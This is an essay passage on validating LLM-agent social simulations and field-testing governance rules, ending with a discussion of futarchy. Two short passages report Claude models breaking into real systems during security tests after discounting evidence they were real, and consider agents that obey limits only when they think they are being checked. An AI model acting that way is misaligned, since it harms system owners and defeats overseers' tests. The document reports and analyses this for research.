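Few builders of simulated societies have compared simulated effects with real ones. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers in which interacting language-model agents represent people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, and in 22 the only main check was subjective. The most common check was whether the behaviour looked believable, as judged by the researchers themselves, paid online workers or, in several papers, another language model. In other papers, the researchers pointed out a resemblance to a known social pattern without measuring it. Larooij and Törnberg criticise Project Sid, the Minecraft society, among others, for this.

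Believability is a weak test because people are poor at telling machine-written text from human text. When researchers measured the difference, the agents' messages were longer, more polite and more articulate than people's. Larooij and Törnberg also found that researchers with real data often checked the wrong thing. Someone who simulates a social platform to test a new feed algorithm needs to know when users react to one another and how the feed changes that. Many such papers instead compared the style of the agents' posts with real ones, which matters only if the algorithm responds to style.

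Most of the 35 papers reported a single run, and none included what Larooij and Törnberg considered an adequate test of how the results depend on the settings. Their search ended in March 2025, and practice may have improved since. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies and found that most included some comparison with real data. But the two teams chose their papers differently, so the contrast is only weak evidence of improvement.

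### Changing the format of a persona

Before comparing a simulation with people, a researcher can run a robustness audit, which tests whether a simulated result holds when design details that should not matter, such as the wording of instructions, are changed. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) used one of the simplest games to show why these audits are necessary in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*.

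In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Ye and colleagues had language-model agents play ten rounds and ran every version of the game 30 times. Each agent received a persona, a short description of the character it should play. The persona always described the agent as strategic and wanting to maximise its payoff, and only its layout differed between versions. One was a paragraph of prose, another a bulleted list and another a table of labels and values.

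When GPT-5.2 agents played each other, those given the bulleted persona cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the prose persona. The same format change changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2.

Ye and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 play against a program that always cooperated. Agents given the table earned 2 more points per round than agents given the prose. Against that opponent, a player earns 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so 2 points is the largest possible gap. Agents given the table must therefore have defected in practically every round, and those given the prose in practically none. A researcher who used only one format could have concluded that GPT-5.2 is reliably selfish or reliably cooperative.

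Other changes mattered less. Describing the game in moral terms made agents more cooperative, but changing how the program displayed earlier rounds usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points. It would have been hard to predict that the layout of the persona would matter so much more than the layout of the earlier rounds.

Sensitivity does not always count against a simulation. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions about regulating AI. When the network started with slightly more links between like-minded agents, the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46 to 54 per cent. Real networks also differ in this way, so the result limits the claim to certain networks. However, a result that depends on whether the agents' descriptions use bullet points is not evidence about real people, because that formatting corresponds to nothing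 in them.

Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims should require more thorough audits. A researcher who only wants to suggest a possibility should at least show that the result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. A researcher who wants to explain why something happens should also vary the agents' descriptions, their memory, who interacts with whom and how the study measures the outcome. Claims about policies, such as a recommendation that a city adopt a particular voting system, need the most thorough audit, because officials may read a simulated effect as a forecast. The standard rises further when the stakes are high or the simulated world is open-ended.

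Ye and colleagues address two possible objections to such audits, that they cost too much and that experiments with people are also sensitive to small details. They answer that researchers can focus on the choices most likely to affect their claim and say which ones they left untested. They add that other fields have developed standard ways of handling their own sensitivities, which is a reason for this field to do the same.

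Comparing two rules requires a slightly different audit from the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the rules stayed the same. Suppose that a fine raises cooperation from 15 to 35 per cent among agents with bulleted personas, and from 91 to 95 per cent among agents with prose ones. The fine helps in both formats, but by 20 percentage points in one and 4 in the other, so any estimate of its effect depends on the format. A researcher therefore has to run both rules in every format and compare the differences. Even a result that holds in every format may not be true of people. DeepSeek V3.2 was very stable, but it could still play quite unlike a human being.

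### Simulated and human effects side by side

The best evidence in favour of simulation comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026), which collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated how various Americans would respond to each version of the materials, and the researchers calculated the effects from its answers. An earlier version of the study, *AI Forecasting* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar et al.), reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as good as that of human forecasters. The predictions remained accurate for unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 could not have read about.

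A high correlation means that the model is good at telling larger effects from smaller ones, but its estimates can still be far too large or too small. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed 156 of the comparisons. They measured how much smaller GPT-4's squared errors were than the errors from always predicting no effect. The raw predictions reduced the errors by only 10 per cent, but rescaling them using other experiments in the collection increased the reduction to 66 per cent. GPT-4 had ranked the effects roughly correctly but misjudged their size. Working out how much to rescale requires human results from similar experiments.

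Shao and colleagues also exposed a weakness in a common test of success, which counts a simulated effect as a match if it reliably falls within some margin of the human one. They used a margin of 0.2 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary), and GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 human effects. But many of the human effects were close to zero, and a prediction of no effect would have matched 42 of the same 58. A simulation that didn't respond to the interventions at all, but had as much random noise as GPT-4's, would be expected to match about 61.

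The number of matches is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 responded to the interventions. Better evidence is that GPT-4 matched 16 effects that a prediction of zero missed, when fewer than two would be expected by chance. Governance researchers should also look for effects that their simulation matches and a prediction of zero misses. If a new ballot paper has no effect on real voters, even a simulation in which nothing ever has an effect will predict that result correctly.

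In the same paper, Shao and colleagues compared simulations using a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the results of two experiments on people. In one experiment, 4,003 Americans answered questions about climate action, and some first read that 79 per cent of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. Reading this had almost no effect on people's intention to speak out, and the simulated effect was close to the human one. It did change what people believed about others, but the simulated effect on those beliefs was only about a fifth as large.

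They also simulated groups of five who had to pool information before making a decision. Each member knew facts that others did not, and the researchers counted how many of 30 facts came up in discussion. In the human experiment, which had 70 groups in each condition, an AI facilitator increased that number by 2.9. The increase was smaller in groups simulated by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen, and the facilitator seemed to reduce the number of facts discussed in Mistral's groups. The plausible range for the human increase is 1.3 to 4.5, so Qwen's difference from the human result could be due to chance, but the differences for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Mistral are too large for that.

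Without a facilitator, the groups simulated by Sonnet mentioned 27.2 of the 30 facts. Even a perfect facilitator could have added only 2.8, which is less than facilitators added in human groups. The simulated members already shared information so freely that they had little need for a facilitator. If a simulation produces an unrealistic group outcome under the old rule, it may be impossible to measure the effect of the new one.

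Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, compare adding news posts to simulated feeds with a field experiment that put more news into people's YouTube recommendations. They gave 13,835 agents running on GPT-4o-mini a feed of 40 real Twitter/X posts at each of 20 steps. For this comparison, some agents saw two or four extra news posts in place of other posts. In other conditions, agents saw two news posts near the top of the feed or two that appeared to come from celebrities.

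| Change | Outcome | Effect in people | Effect in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message about support for climate action (Shao and colleagues) | Intention to speak out, in standard deviations | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Same message | Beliefs about others, in standard deviations | 0.351 | 0.065 |
| AI facilitator (Shao and colleagues) | Facts mentioned, out of 30 | +2.9 | Sonnet +1.0; Qwen +1.4; Mistral −1.8 |
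| More news in the feed (Li, Wertz and colleagues) | News as a share of activity, in percentage points | +16.3 | Two posts +6.6; four posts +11.0 |

The YouTube experiment had also added more news than the simulation, so Li, Wertz and colleagues divided each effect by the increase in news that produced it. In the YouTube experiment, each extra percentage point of news in the feed raised news watching by 1.36 points. In the simulation, the figures were 1.33 with two extra posts and 1.11 with four.

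The agreement is encouraging but less close than it looks. In the simulation, each extra post had a smaller effect as the number of posts grew. If that decline continued linearly to the amount of news the YouTube users saw, the figure would be about 1.0, a quarter below the human result. The two studies also measured different behavior, since people watched videos while the agents liked, shared and commented on posts or followed accounts.

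Moving news to the top of the feed had by far the largest effect in the simulation, more than four times that of adding four posts, but this is also the most doubtful result. Li, Wertz and colleagues had no human experiment to compare it with, and they warn against trusting the size of the effect. Even in the unmodified feed, 70 per cent of the agents' reactions were to the first three posts. People scroll through a feed, but the model receives the whole feed as one long text, and language models tend to treat the beginning of a long text differently from the middle.

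Most of these comparisons involve people responding individually to something they read. Even the agents in the social media study reacted to real posts rather than negotiating with each other. There is much less evidence about groups whose members must live with each other's decisions, and most governance mechanisms are meant for such groups.

### Where the errors come from

Language models tend to simulate the same typical person repeatedly. In a number-guessing game described by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 and people both answered 33, 50 and 66 most often, but GPT-4 chose other numbers far less often than people did. Fewer than half of the studies in their review checked whether the agents varied as much as people do, and most of those that checked found less variety. Giving each agent a different life story does not solve this, because agents with different stories can still act alike.

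Too little variety can reverse a group's behaviour even when the average is right, as it did in the two beehives with the same average threshold. It also leaves out the people many rules exist to restrain. If one resident in fifty would try to buy votes, a simulated town of fifty typical residents may contain nobody who does, and a voting system with no protection against bribery will pass the test. Wu and colleagues accept that some questions need less variety. Simple models of segregation, for example, produce divided neighbourhoods even when all the agents follow the same rule. Wu and colleagues advise researchers to claim only broad group-level patterns when agents vary too little.

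Training chatbots to be helpful and polite is another source of error, because it may make the agents give way more readily than people would. If the agents rarely disagree, it is hard to assess a procedure for settling disputes. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, warn that interaction can turn such tendencies into an artificial consensus across a whole group, but say researchers need to test for this directly rather than assume it. In one simulation that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, agents followed earlier likes and dislikes more strongly than people do, which fits this concern.

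Simulated groups can also be less cooperative than real ones. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) placed language models in public goods games with sanctions and compared them with the people in an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, where most participants came to prefer the group with sanctions. Models that reason at length before acting tended to become free riders. A researcher therefore cannot correct for agreeableness by making every agent more selfish by the same amount.

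The experiment may also have been in a model's training data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the American climate experiment in all 20 of Shao and colleagues' checks, though it never reproduced the 79 per cent figure from memory. Wu and colleagues point out that removing names and dates may not help, because a model can often infer which event or study a prompt describes. GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments shows that memory can't explain all accurate predictions. But memory could still make simulations look more accurate on famous games than they would be on a new mechanism, which has no published results to remember.

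Finally, agents may behave differently because they believe they are in a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

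This belief could distort the result of a governance trial in either direction. An agent may vote to expel a neighbour, or rob one, if it thinks nothing is real and nobody will suffer, or it may keep every rule if it thinks somebody is grading it. Human volunteers also know they are in an experiment, but they take home real money, whereas an agent's fish and credits exist only in the text it reads.

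### The case for using simulations anyway

Defenders of the method mostly accept these limits and argue that simulations are useful for choosing what to test on people. Suppose a council has twenty designs for a ballot paper and enough money to try three on real voters. If it picks three at random, it has a 15 per cent chance of including the best one. A simulation that ranks the designs even moderately well would improve on that, even if it got the size of every effect wrong. GPT-4's results on the 70 experiments suggest that models can produce such rankings for messages and survey questions. The main drawback is that the council would never test a good design that the simulation wrongly ranked near the bottom, so it might reserve one of the three places for a design chosen at random.

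Critics of the method recommend similar uses. Li and Ji suggest using simulated effects to generate hypotheses and screen designs before human studies. Taillandier and colleagues consider language-model agents most valuable in games and participatory exercises, where the aim is to create a convincing character. They find exploratory work defensible if a pattern persists across different random seeds, prompt wordings and models. To explain causes, they would use the language model only for a limited part of a conventional agent-based model whose other rules anyone can inspect. They think current models cannot precisely forecast a policy's impact.

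Jacy Anthis, a researcher who defends the method in Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico*, argues that society and technology change so fast that social science needs tools that can keep up. Further training may improve these tools. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from over 400,000 people in 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, the best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36 per cent better. The simulated answers thus became more realistic, including in their variety, but given Li and Ji's results, predictions of the experiments' effects may not have improved as much.

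*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and Sun, 2026) proposes a way to use simulations in research that has to reach firm conclusions. Most researchers adjust their prompts or models until simulated people seem interchangeable with real ones. Hullman and colleagues contrast this with statistical calibration, in which a researcher collects some human data and uses it to correct the simulated result.

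Researchers can use a small pilot to correct a simulation's bias. Suppose a simulation of 10,000 residents predicts that a new ballot paper will raise turnout by 12 percentage points. In a pilot with 400 real residents, turnout rises by 7 points, but among simulated versions of the same 400 it rises by 11. The simulation is 4 points too high for this group, so the corrected estimate for all residents is 12 − 4 = 8 points. This correction removes the bias on average, even if the simulation is bad at predicting which residents will vote. If it predicts this fairly well, the corrected estimate is also more precise than the pilot's 7 points; otherwise, the simulation adds little. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several such methods improve precision and how to divide a budget between human participants and simulated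 predictions.

Calibration reduces the number of human participants needed, but researchers still need to test the new rule in a human trial. It also works best when people respond independently of each other. If the mechanism governs a whole town, 400 residents of one town count as only one observation of how a town behaves, so the researcher would need several real towns to correct the simulation.

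Pre-tests can also find faults that have little to do with human nature, such as the early closing of ballots in Emergence World. It hardly matters for these faults whether the agents imitate people convincingly.

### When AI agents are the target

Much of this criticism concerns using agents to predict how people will behave, which a company does not need to do if it is testing rules for its own AI agents. If fifty agents running on the same model behave almost identically in the test, they may well do so at work, and the company should design its rules for that. Their agreeableness is also a real trait of the population the rules will govern. The test is less representative when other companies' agents take part, because testing with one model then leaves out most of the variety.

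Robustness audits are still necessary, but their purpose is now to check that a rule works with the instructions and model the agents will actually use. A company that writes all its agents' instructions can choose one format and test only that. If customers write the instructions, some will use prose and others bullet points, so the company needs to test whether its rule works with different formats. It must also test the rule with the model it plans to use, because the best market rule for one model was the worst for another. If it later replaces the model, it must repeat the test.

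Agents' knowledge of published experiments can make simulation results misleading. An agent may cooperate in a public goods game because it recognises the game from the many texts that discuss it, but fail to recognise the same problem in a queue for computing time. A test that resembles the agents' ordinary work partly avoids this bias.

Awareness of being tested becomes a more serious problem, because the models in Anthropic's four cases were themselves AI agents whose conduct people wanted to control. If agents keep to a limit on computing time only when they think they are being checked, the rule will look effective in every test and fail in real work. The company can run the same task with and without signs that it is a test and compare the results. A difference would reveal the problem, but finding none would be only partly reassuring, because the agents might have recognised both versions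 as tests. The company can also compare the agents' behaviour in the test with logs of their real work under the existing rule, a comparison most councils could not make for their residents.

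## What small real-world trials add

A council that cannot check whether its simulated residents behave like real ones can try the new rule in a few neighbourhoods. A trial takes longer and costs more than a simulation, and its results are often less precise. But it tests the rule with residents who have to live with the outcome and officials who may lack the time or desire to apply it well.

Most of the simulated worlds described so far leave out five things. Their inhabitants seldom have to consent to a rule or regard it as legitimate. They include few incumbents, people who benefit from the present arrangements and may block a new rule or turn it to their own advantage. Software or the experimenter enforces the rule, so enforcement doesn't depend on officials. The stakes end with the session, and nobody inside the world can change the terms of the test. Several field experiments, in which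 researchers randomly assign a rule to some real communities and not to others, show how much these omissions can matter.

### Voting on village projects in Indonesia

Legitimacy is easy to miss because it can change while the decisions stay the same. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, compared two ways of choosing building projects in 49 Indonesian villages. A national programme let each village propose two projects, such as a road or a water supply, one on behalf of everybody and one on behalf of the women. Normally, hamlet representatives chose both at meetings. A typical meeting had about 48 people, mostly officials or local leaders, in villages averaging 2,200 inhabitants. Olken kept the meetings in 32 villages and assigned the other 17 to vote by paper ballot. Turnout in these votes averaged 807 people, or 79 per cent of those eligible. The hamlets nominated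 the options under both procedures.

The vote had almost no effect on the type of general project chosen. Roads and bridges made up 59 per cent of the choices in the voting villages and 61 per cent in the others. The women's projects changed more, going to poorer hamlets more often, although the types of project moved somewhat closer to what village leaders preferred. Olken suggests that the ballot gave poorer women more say in the final choice but not in what their hamlet nominated.

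Voting raised satisfaction much more than it changed which projects were chosen. The share of villagers who thought the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in the voting villages, and the share who expected to benefit was 18 points higher. Villagers were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute labour, money or food. Most of the increase remained after Olken controlled for which project had won and its location. For the women's project, on which only women voted, satisfaction rose only among women. Taking part therefore seems to matter in itself. A modeller who compared the two procedures only by the type of general project they selected would have missed this benefit.

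These are survey answers, though, and Olken collected them before anything was built. The programme later funded only 12 of the 49 general projects, and satisfaction may fade among people who voted for a project that was not funded. Local leaders may also learn to influence the vote. Villagers in the voting villages were 34 percentage points more likely to report that somebody had lobbied them. One village head, who needed a particular hamlet's support in the next election, persuaded a second hamlet to vote for the first hamlet's project by promising to seek a road for the second one later. Players cannot make such a promise in a game that ends once they have voted.

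### The same contract from two employers in Kenya

Enforcement and capture matter more when a rule threatens somebody's job. Several countries have tried hiring extra teachers on fixed-term contracts, which cost less than civil service posts and, in theory, last only as long as the teacher does well. When Kenya's government planned to do this nationally, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues used the pilot to test who should run the scheme (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, 2018). They randomly divided 192 public primary schools into three equal groups. Each school in one group got a contract teacher through the ministry of education, each school in another got one through the charity World Vision Kenya, and the third group got none. The ministry and the charity offered identical contracts.

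After 17 months, pupils in the charity's schools scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils in schools without a contract teacher, enough to lift an average pupil from the 50th to the 57th percentile. In the ministry's schools the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The teachers' observable characteristics explained little of this gap. The ministry paid salaries three months late on average, compared with two months for the charity, and its schools were less likely to receive a monitoring visit. Bold and colleagues also cite a case in India where government supervisors sabotaged a programme to monitor nurses' attendance.

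The politics also changed during the pilot. Four months after it began, under political pressure, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and organised a strike, and in September 2011, a month before the researchers tested the pupils, the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent. The agreement did not cover the pilot's teachers, but 38 per cent of those employed by the ministry felt that the union had represented them, compared with 15 per cent of those employed by the charity. Teachers who expect a permanent post have less reason to worry about contract renewal. The researchers estimate that the backlash accounts for roughly half of the gap between the two employers, but this estimate is based on correlations, because they did not assign contact with the union at random.

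The main comparison also depends on an adjustment for starting scores, which happened to be higher in the ministry's schools. Without the adjustment, the two effects are 0.15 and 0.12, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Adjusting is reasonable, since the researchers found no sign that anyone had tampered with the random draw.

Field trials are also smaller than they look, because people in the same place resemble each other. If a trial tests *N* people in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between members of a group, the results are about as precise as those from

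*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *r*)

unrelated people. The Kenyan trial tested 8,812 pupils at the end, about 47 per school, and the correlation was 0.33. By this formula they were worth about 545 unrelated pupils.

Even with these doubts, the trial is good evidence that a mechanism's effect depends on who implements it. A contract that rewards good work with renewal can motivate only teachers who believe the employer would let a bad teacher go. The employer's payroll, inspectors and relations with the union all affect that belief. Because these aren't in the contract, a charity that hands a tested contract to a ministry hands over only part of what it tested.

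Governments can still run such schemes. Ministry schools that combined higher pay, central hiring and a trained committee of parents and staff gained 0.53 standard deviations, although only four schools were assigned this combination. The national programme left out the committee training, and the pilot version closest to that programme had the worst result of all the ministry's variants, again in only four schools. Mass deworming did move successfully from trials to government campaigns. A pill's effect probably depends less on who hands it out, because it works whether or not the patient believes the ministry's promises.

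### Community monitoring of clinics in Uganda

A mechanism can also lose its effect when the implementer stays much the same. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) tested a way for Ugandan villagers to hold their clinics to account. Local charities organised meetings where villagers discussed their clinic's performance and decided what to ask of its staff. A year later, villagers were monitoring the clinics more closely and more of them were using the clinics. Treatment had improved and fewer young children were dying.

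*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports a later and larger trial that copied this design as closely as possible. It covered 187 health centres and 7,288 households. Charities again gave villagers a report card on their health centre, helped them and the staff write separate plans, and brought the two sides together to agree on a joint one. After 20 months, the quality of care had improved by 0.07 standard deviations and patients' satisfaction by 0.08. Health centres ran out of important drugs less often. But the researchers found no increase in monitoring by villagers or in use of the health centres, and no fall in child deaths.

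Charities ran both trials, so the Kenyan explanation does not fit. Raffler and colleagues point instead to Uganda's progress between the trials. Deaths before the age of five fell from 117 per 1,000 children in 2004 to 59 in 2014. When more sick people already go to a clinic, there is less to gain from persuading the rest. In a comparison of similar programmes in six settings, clinic use rose only in the three where child mortality had been highest. The later Ugandan trial also reduced child deaths in the areas where they had been most common. Six settings are too few to be conclusive, and the researchers examined many subgroups, so some of this pattern may be chance. Chance may also have exaggerated the early result, since researchers are more likely to repeat a trial that had a striking result. Whatever the explanation, a simulation tuned to match Ugandan villagers in 2004 would have been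 a poor guide to Uganda ten years later.

The later trial suggests that officials mattered, since the effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where local government officials attended the meetings. Officials could discipline the staff, while villagers had no real way to punish anyone. (The players in Ostrom's laboratory could pay a fee to fine each other, so her experiments left out this problem.) But the officials chose which meetings to attend, and they may have preferred health centres that were already improving. Official involvement also doesn't guarantee success. Uganda's government holds its own public meetings, called barazas, at which citizens can question officials. *The impact of community-based monitoring on public service delivery* (Mogues, Van Campenhout and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of these meetings, and Raffler and colleagues list the effects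 among the weak ones.

### Adding the missing factors to a simulation

A modeller could in principle add all five missing factors to a simulation, some much more easily than others. Incumbents are fairly simple to model as agents who earn their income from the old rule and spend part of it on lobbying, lawsuits or strikes against the new one. Officials can also be agents, with more schools to inspect than they have time for and a payroll that runs three months late. The modeller still has to know who the incumbents are and how overworked the officials are, but interviews and government records can supply much of that information.

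Legitimacy can only be measured in real people. A modeller could make simulated villagers more willing to work on a project if they had voted on it, but would have to decide how much more willing. Olken's 17 percentage points is the kind of figure the modeller would need. Laboratory comparisons of voted and imposed rules, such as DeCaro's, also help.

Long-lasting stakes are harder to include. A program can simulate thirty years in a minute, long enough for a debt to grow or a fish stock to collapse. But it can't show whether villagers will still value their vote after losing ten years in a row, because its answer would only repeat the modeller's starting assumption. Language-model agents might give a plausible answer, but nobody could check it without waiting to see how real villagers respond.

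People who change the test itself are the hardest to include in a simulation. The AI agents in Rehm's fishery could pass laws, but only of the kinds his simulator accepted, and they could not end the experiment or adopt its rules elsewhere before the results were in. Kenya's government did the equivalent of adopting the rules early. In Indonesia, three villages ended up with a different procedure from the one they had been assigned by lot, and Olken had to analyse them under their original assignment so that the reason for the switch could not bias the comparison. A modeller who knows what happened in Kenya can let a simulated ministry expand a programme early. But people will always think of moves the modeller did not include, and a field trial is one of the few ways to discover them.

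### From simulation to adoption

Each kind of test is best at detecting different faults, so it makes sense to run them in order of cost and potential harm. The table shows one possible sequence.

| Step | What it can rule out | Result that should stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rules with faults of their own, such as loopholes or deadlocks | The rule fails even with cooperative agents, while a familiar rule works in the same world |
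| Laboratory | Rules that people misunderstand or exploit when money is at stake | Experienced players still do worse than under the existing rule |
| Reversible pilot | Rules that officials cannot run or residents will not accept | Officials do not apply the rule as written, or the losing side refuses to accept its decisions |
| Staged adoption | Rules that work only while they are new or rare | The benefit disappears as more places join, or opponents rewrite the rule |

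Before each step, the designers should decide which results would make them stop. They can still revise a design after stopping. If a pilot fails because the inspectors never came, for example, they can write a version that needs fewer inspections and test it in the laboratory again. Some rules, such as those for auctions, can move through the sequence faster than others.

The body that would run the mechanism should also run the pilot. Kenya's contract-teacher scheme would have passed its trial if World Vision alone had managed it. A council can ask areas to volunteer and then draw lots among them, which gives a fair comparison and respects residents' consent, but the result will apply only to places willing to take part. Consent is less of a problem in an organisation whose members can all leave, so a club could pilot even futarchy without asking a legislature.

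A pilot is reversible only if somebody has the power and the motive to end it. The 18,000 Kenyan teachers had two-year contracts that the government had declared non-renewable, but within a year they had permanent posts. An expiry date therefore offers little protection if the pilot creates a group that can keep it going. Keeping the old procedure running nearby helps, because it then doesn't have to be rebuilt if the pilot ends. Agreeing beforehand on who decides whether to end the pilot also helps.

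Staged adoption can continue the experiment. Suppose sixty towns will adopt a new budget vote in random order, twenty a year. During the first year, researchers can compare the first twenty with the forty still waiting. They could also let most towns in some regions go first and only a few in others, to see whether the effect changes when the rule becomes common, which a small pilot cannot show. The Kenyan union fought over 18,000 jobs, and it would probably have paid little attention to the pilot's 128. *Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2012) quotes a warning by the economist Daron Acemoglu that evidence about a policy's effects is not enough to predict what will happen when a government implements it.

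The whole sequence can easily take five years, since the Kenyan and Ugandan trials each took well over a year for a single step. But a company that governs its own AI agents could apply a new rule to 1 per cent of their real work, compare the results with those from the other 99 per cent, and withdraw the rule the same afternoon.

### Institutions with no small version

Some institutions seem impossible to pilot. A treaty that covers every country leaves none outside it to serve as a control group. The villages, schools and clinics in these trials also belonged to a state that could settle disputes and stop the trial, while countries that sign a treaty have no such authority above them. A fishing quota that works among ten villages may therefore fail among ten governments, even if the number of fish is the same.

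The best reply is that many parts of a world-scale institution have small versions. A global fisheries treaty would need ways to count catches, inspect ships, set quotas and settle disputes. Three countries that share a sea could try all of these. Unlike a village trial, this one would include the problem that members have no government above them and can leave whenever they like. More countries could then join in stages. The Montreal Protocol grew in a similar way, as its members began with partial cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals and tightened them later.

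This reply works less well when an agreement needs everyone to take part. Three countries that agree to fish less may still save their own sea, but three that agree not to develop a dangerous technology may achieve very little if a fourth goes ahead, and they might learn this too late to try again. They could still test the inspections beforehand, for example by having one team hide a forbidden laboratory and another look for it. That would show whether inspectors can catch a cheat, but not whether governments would act on the findings.

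## Futarchy in theory, simulation, laboratory and practice

Futarchy is the mechanism named in the original call for simulated tests. Theorists, modellers, experimenters and a few online organisations have since examined parts of it, and each group found problems that the others' methods could hardly have revealed.

### How futarchy would work

Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, argues that democracies often fail to use what somebody already knows. Voters have little reason to inform themselves, and experts who advise governments lose little if they are wrong. A betting market pays people who correct a wrong price and takes money from those who push it further off. Hanson would therefore keep voting for questions of value and use markets for questions of fact. A decision would go as follows:

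1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare. Hanson calls it GDP+, since it could start from national income and add such things as health, leisure and the environment. Agencies measure it after the fact.
2. When someone proposes a policy, two markets open. One trades contracts on what welfare will be if the policy is adopted, and the other trades contracts on what it will be otherwise.
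3. If the price in the adoption market is clearly higher, the policy becomes law.
4. Everyone who traded in the market for the branch not taken gets their money back. Contracts in the other market pay out once the agencies have measured welfare.

Suppose each contract pays £1 per point of welfare, and the prices are £84 with the policy and £80 without it. A trader who expects 90 points with the policy buys at £84. If the policy passes and the agencies later measure 88 points, the trader gains £4. If the policy doesn't pass, the trader gets the £84 back. The refund is necessary because nobody can measure how the country would have done under a policy it rejected.

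*Futarchy*, a short manifesto by Hanson, who invented the idea, points out that betting markets had predicted American elections better than opinion polls and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's own forecasts. Those markets predicted events but did not decide anything. A later version of Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* works through thirty-three design issues and aims for a design worth testing in a more realistic prototype.

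### What a conditional price means

The main theoretical objection is that comparing the two prices can overstate a policy's benefit. Suppose a policy will bring welfare to either 100 or 40, with equal chances, while the status quo gives 80. Adopting the policy without knowing which would give 70 on average, a loss of 10 points. But officials will find out before they decide, and will adopt the policy only if it is good. A contract in the adoption market then pays out only in the good case, so traders will pay 100 for it. Anyone who compares this with the status quo price of 80 will think that the policy adds 20 points.

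In symbols, with *W* for welfare, the market estimates

*E*[*W* | the policy is adopted] = 100,

but someone deciding whether to adopt it regardless needs

*E*[*W* | do(adopt the policy)] = 70,

where "do" means that the decision-maker imposes the policy whatever the officials have learned. The first number includes good news that would have led to adoption, and the second doesn't.

The officials do no harm if they rely on their own findings, which gives an average of 90. They would be wrong to cite the price of 100 as a reason for adopting the policy before the findings are in. The problem can arise even if their information is imperfect. If their finding is right with probability *q*, the adoption price is 40 + 60*q*, and they have reason to follow a favourable finding only if that price exceeds 80. So whenever officials sensibly adopt a policy on private information, its price will be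 above the status quo, even if the policy is bad on average.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this point in 2015. The best-known version came ten years later in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, where the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision. In the post's example, coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. Traders buy contracts on each coin, and the coin with the higher price is flipped. Its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B, because the trader will get a refund if others discover that B always lands tails and its price collapses, and will win the bet if they discover that it always lands heads.

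Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts cannot fix this if the rules cancel all bets whenever the final price is too low. Two traders may agree about what will happen if the market approves a policy but disagree about what the policy would do if the market rejected it. Their payouts depend only on the cases where the market approves the policy, so they will bid the same amount even though they disagree about the policy's average effect.

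The coin problem was easy to test. Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, set up the two markets and promised to reveal coin B's nature a day before they closed. According to *Experiments with Futarchy*, a post from Manifold's newsletter, coin B's price soon reached 90 per cent.

### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased but thinks designers can avoid the problem, which he calls decision selection bias. It arises when a decision depends on information that appears after traders set the price. One remedy is to let people who know what the decision-makers know trade in the market. In the policy example, their trades would move the adoption price to 100 or 40 before anyone acted on it. Another remedy is to announce the timing of a decision just before it happens, so that traders don't need to allow for later news.

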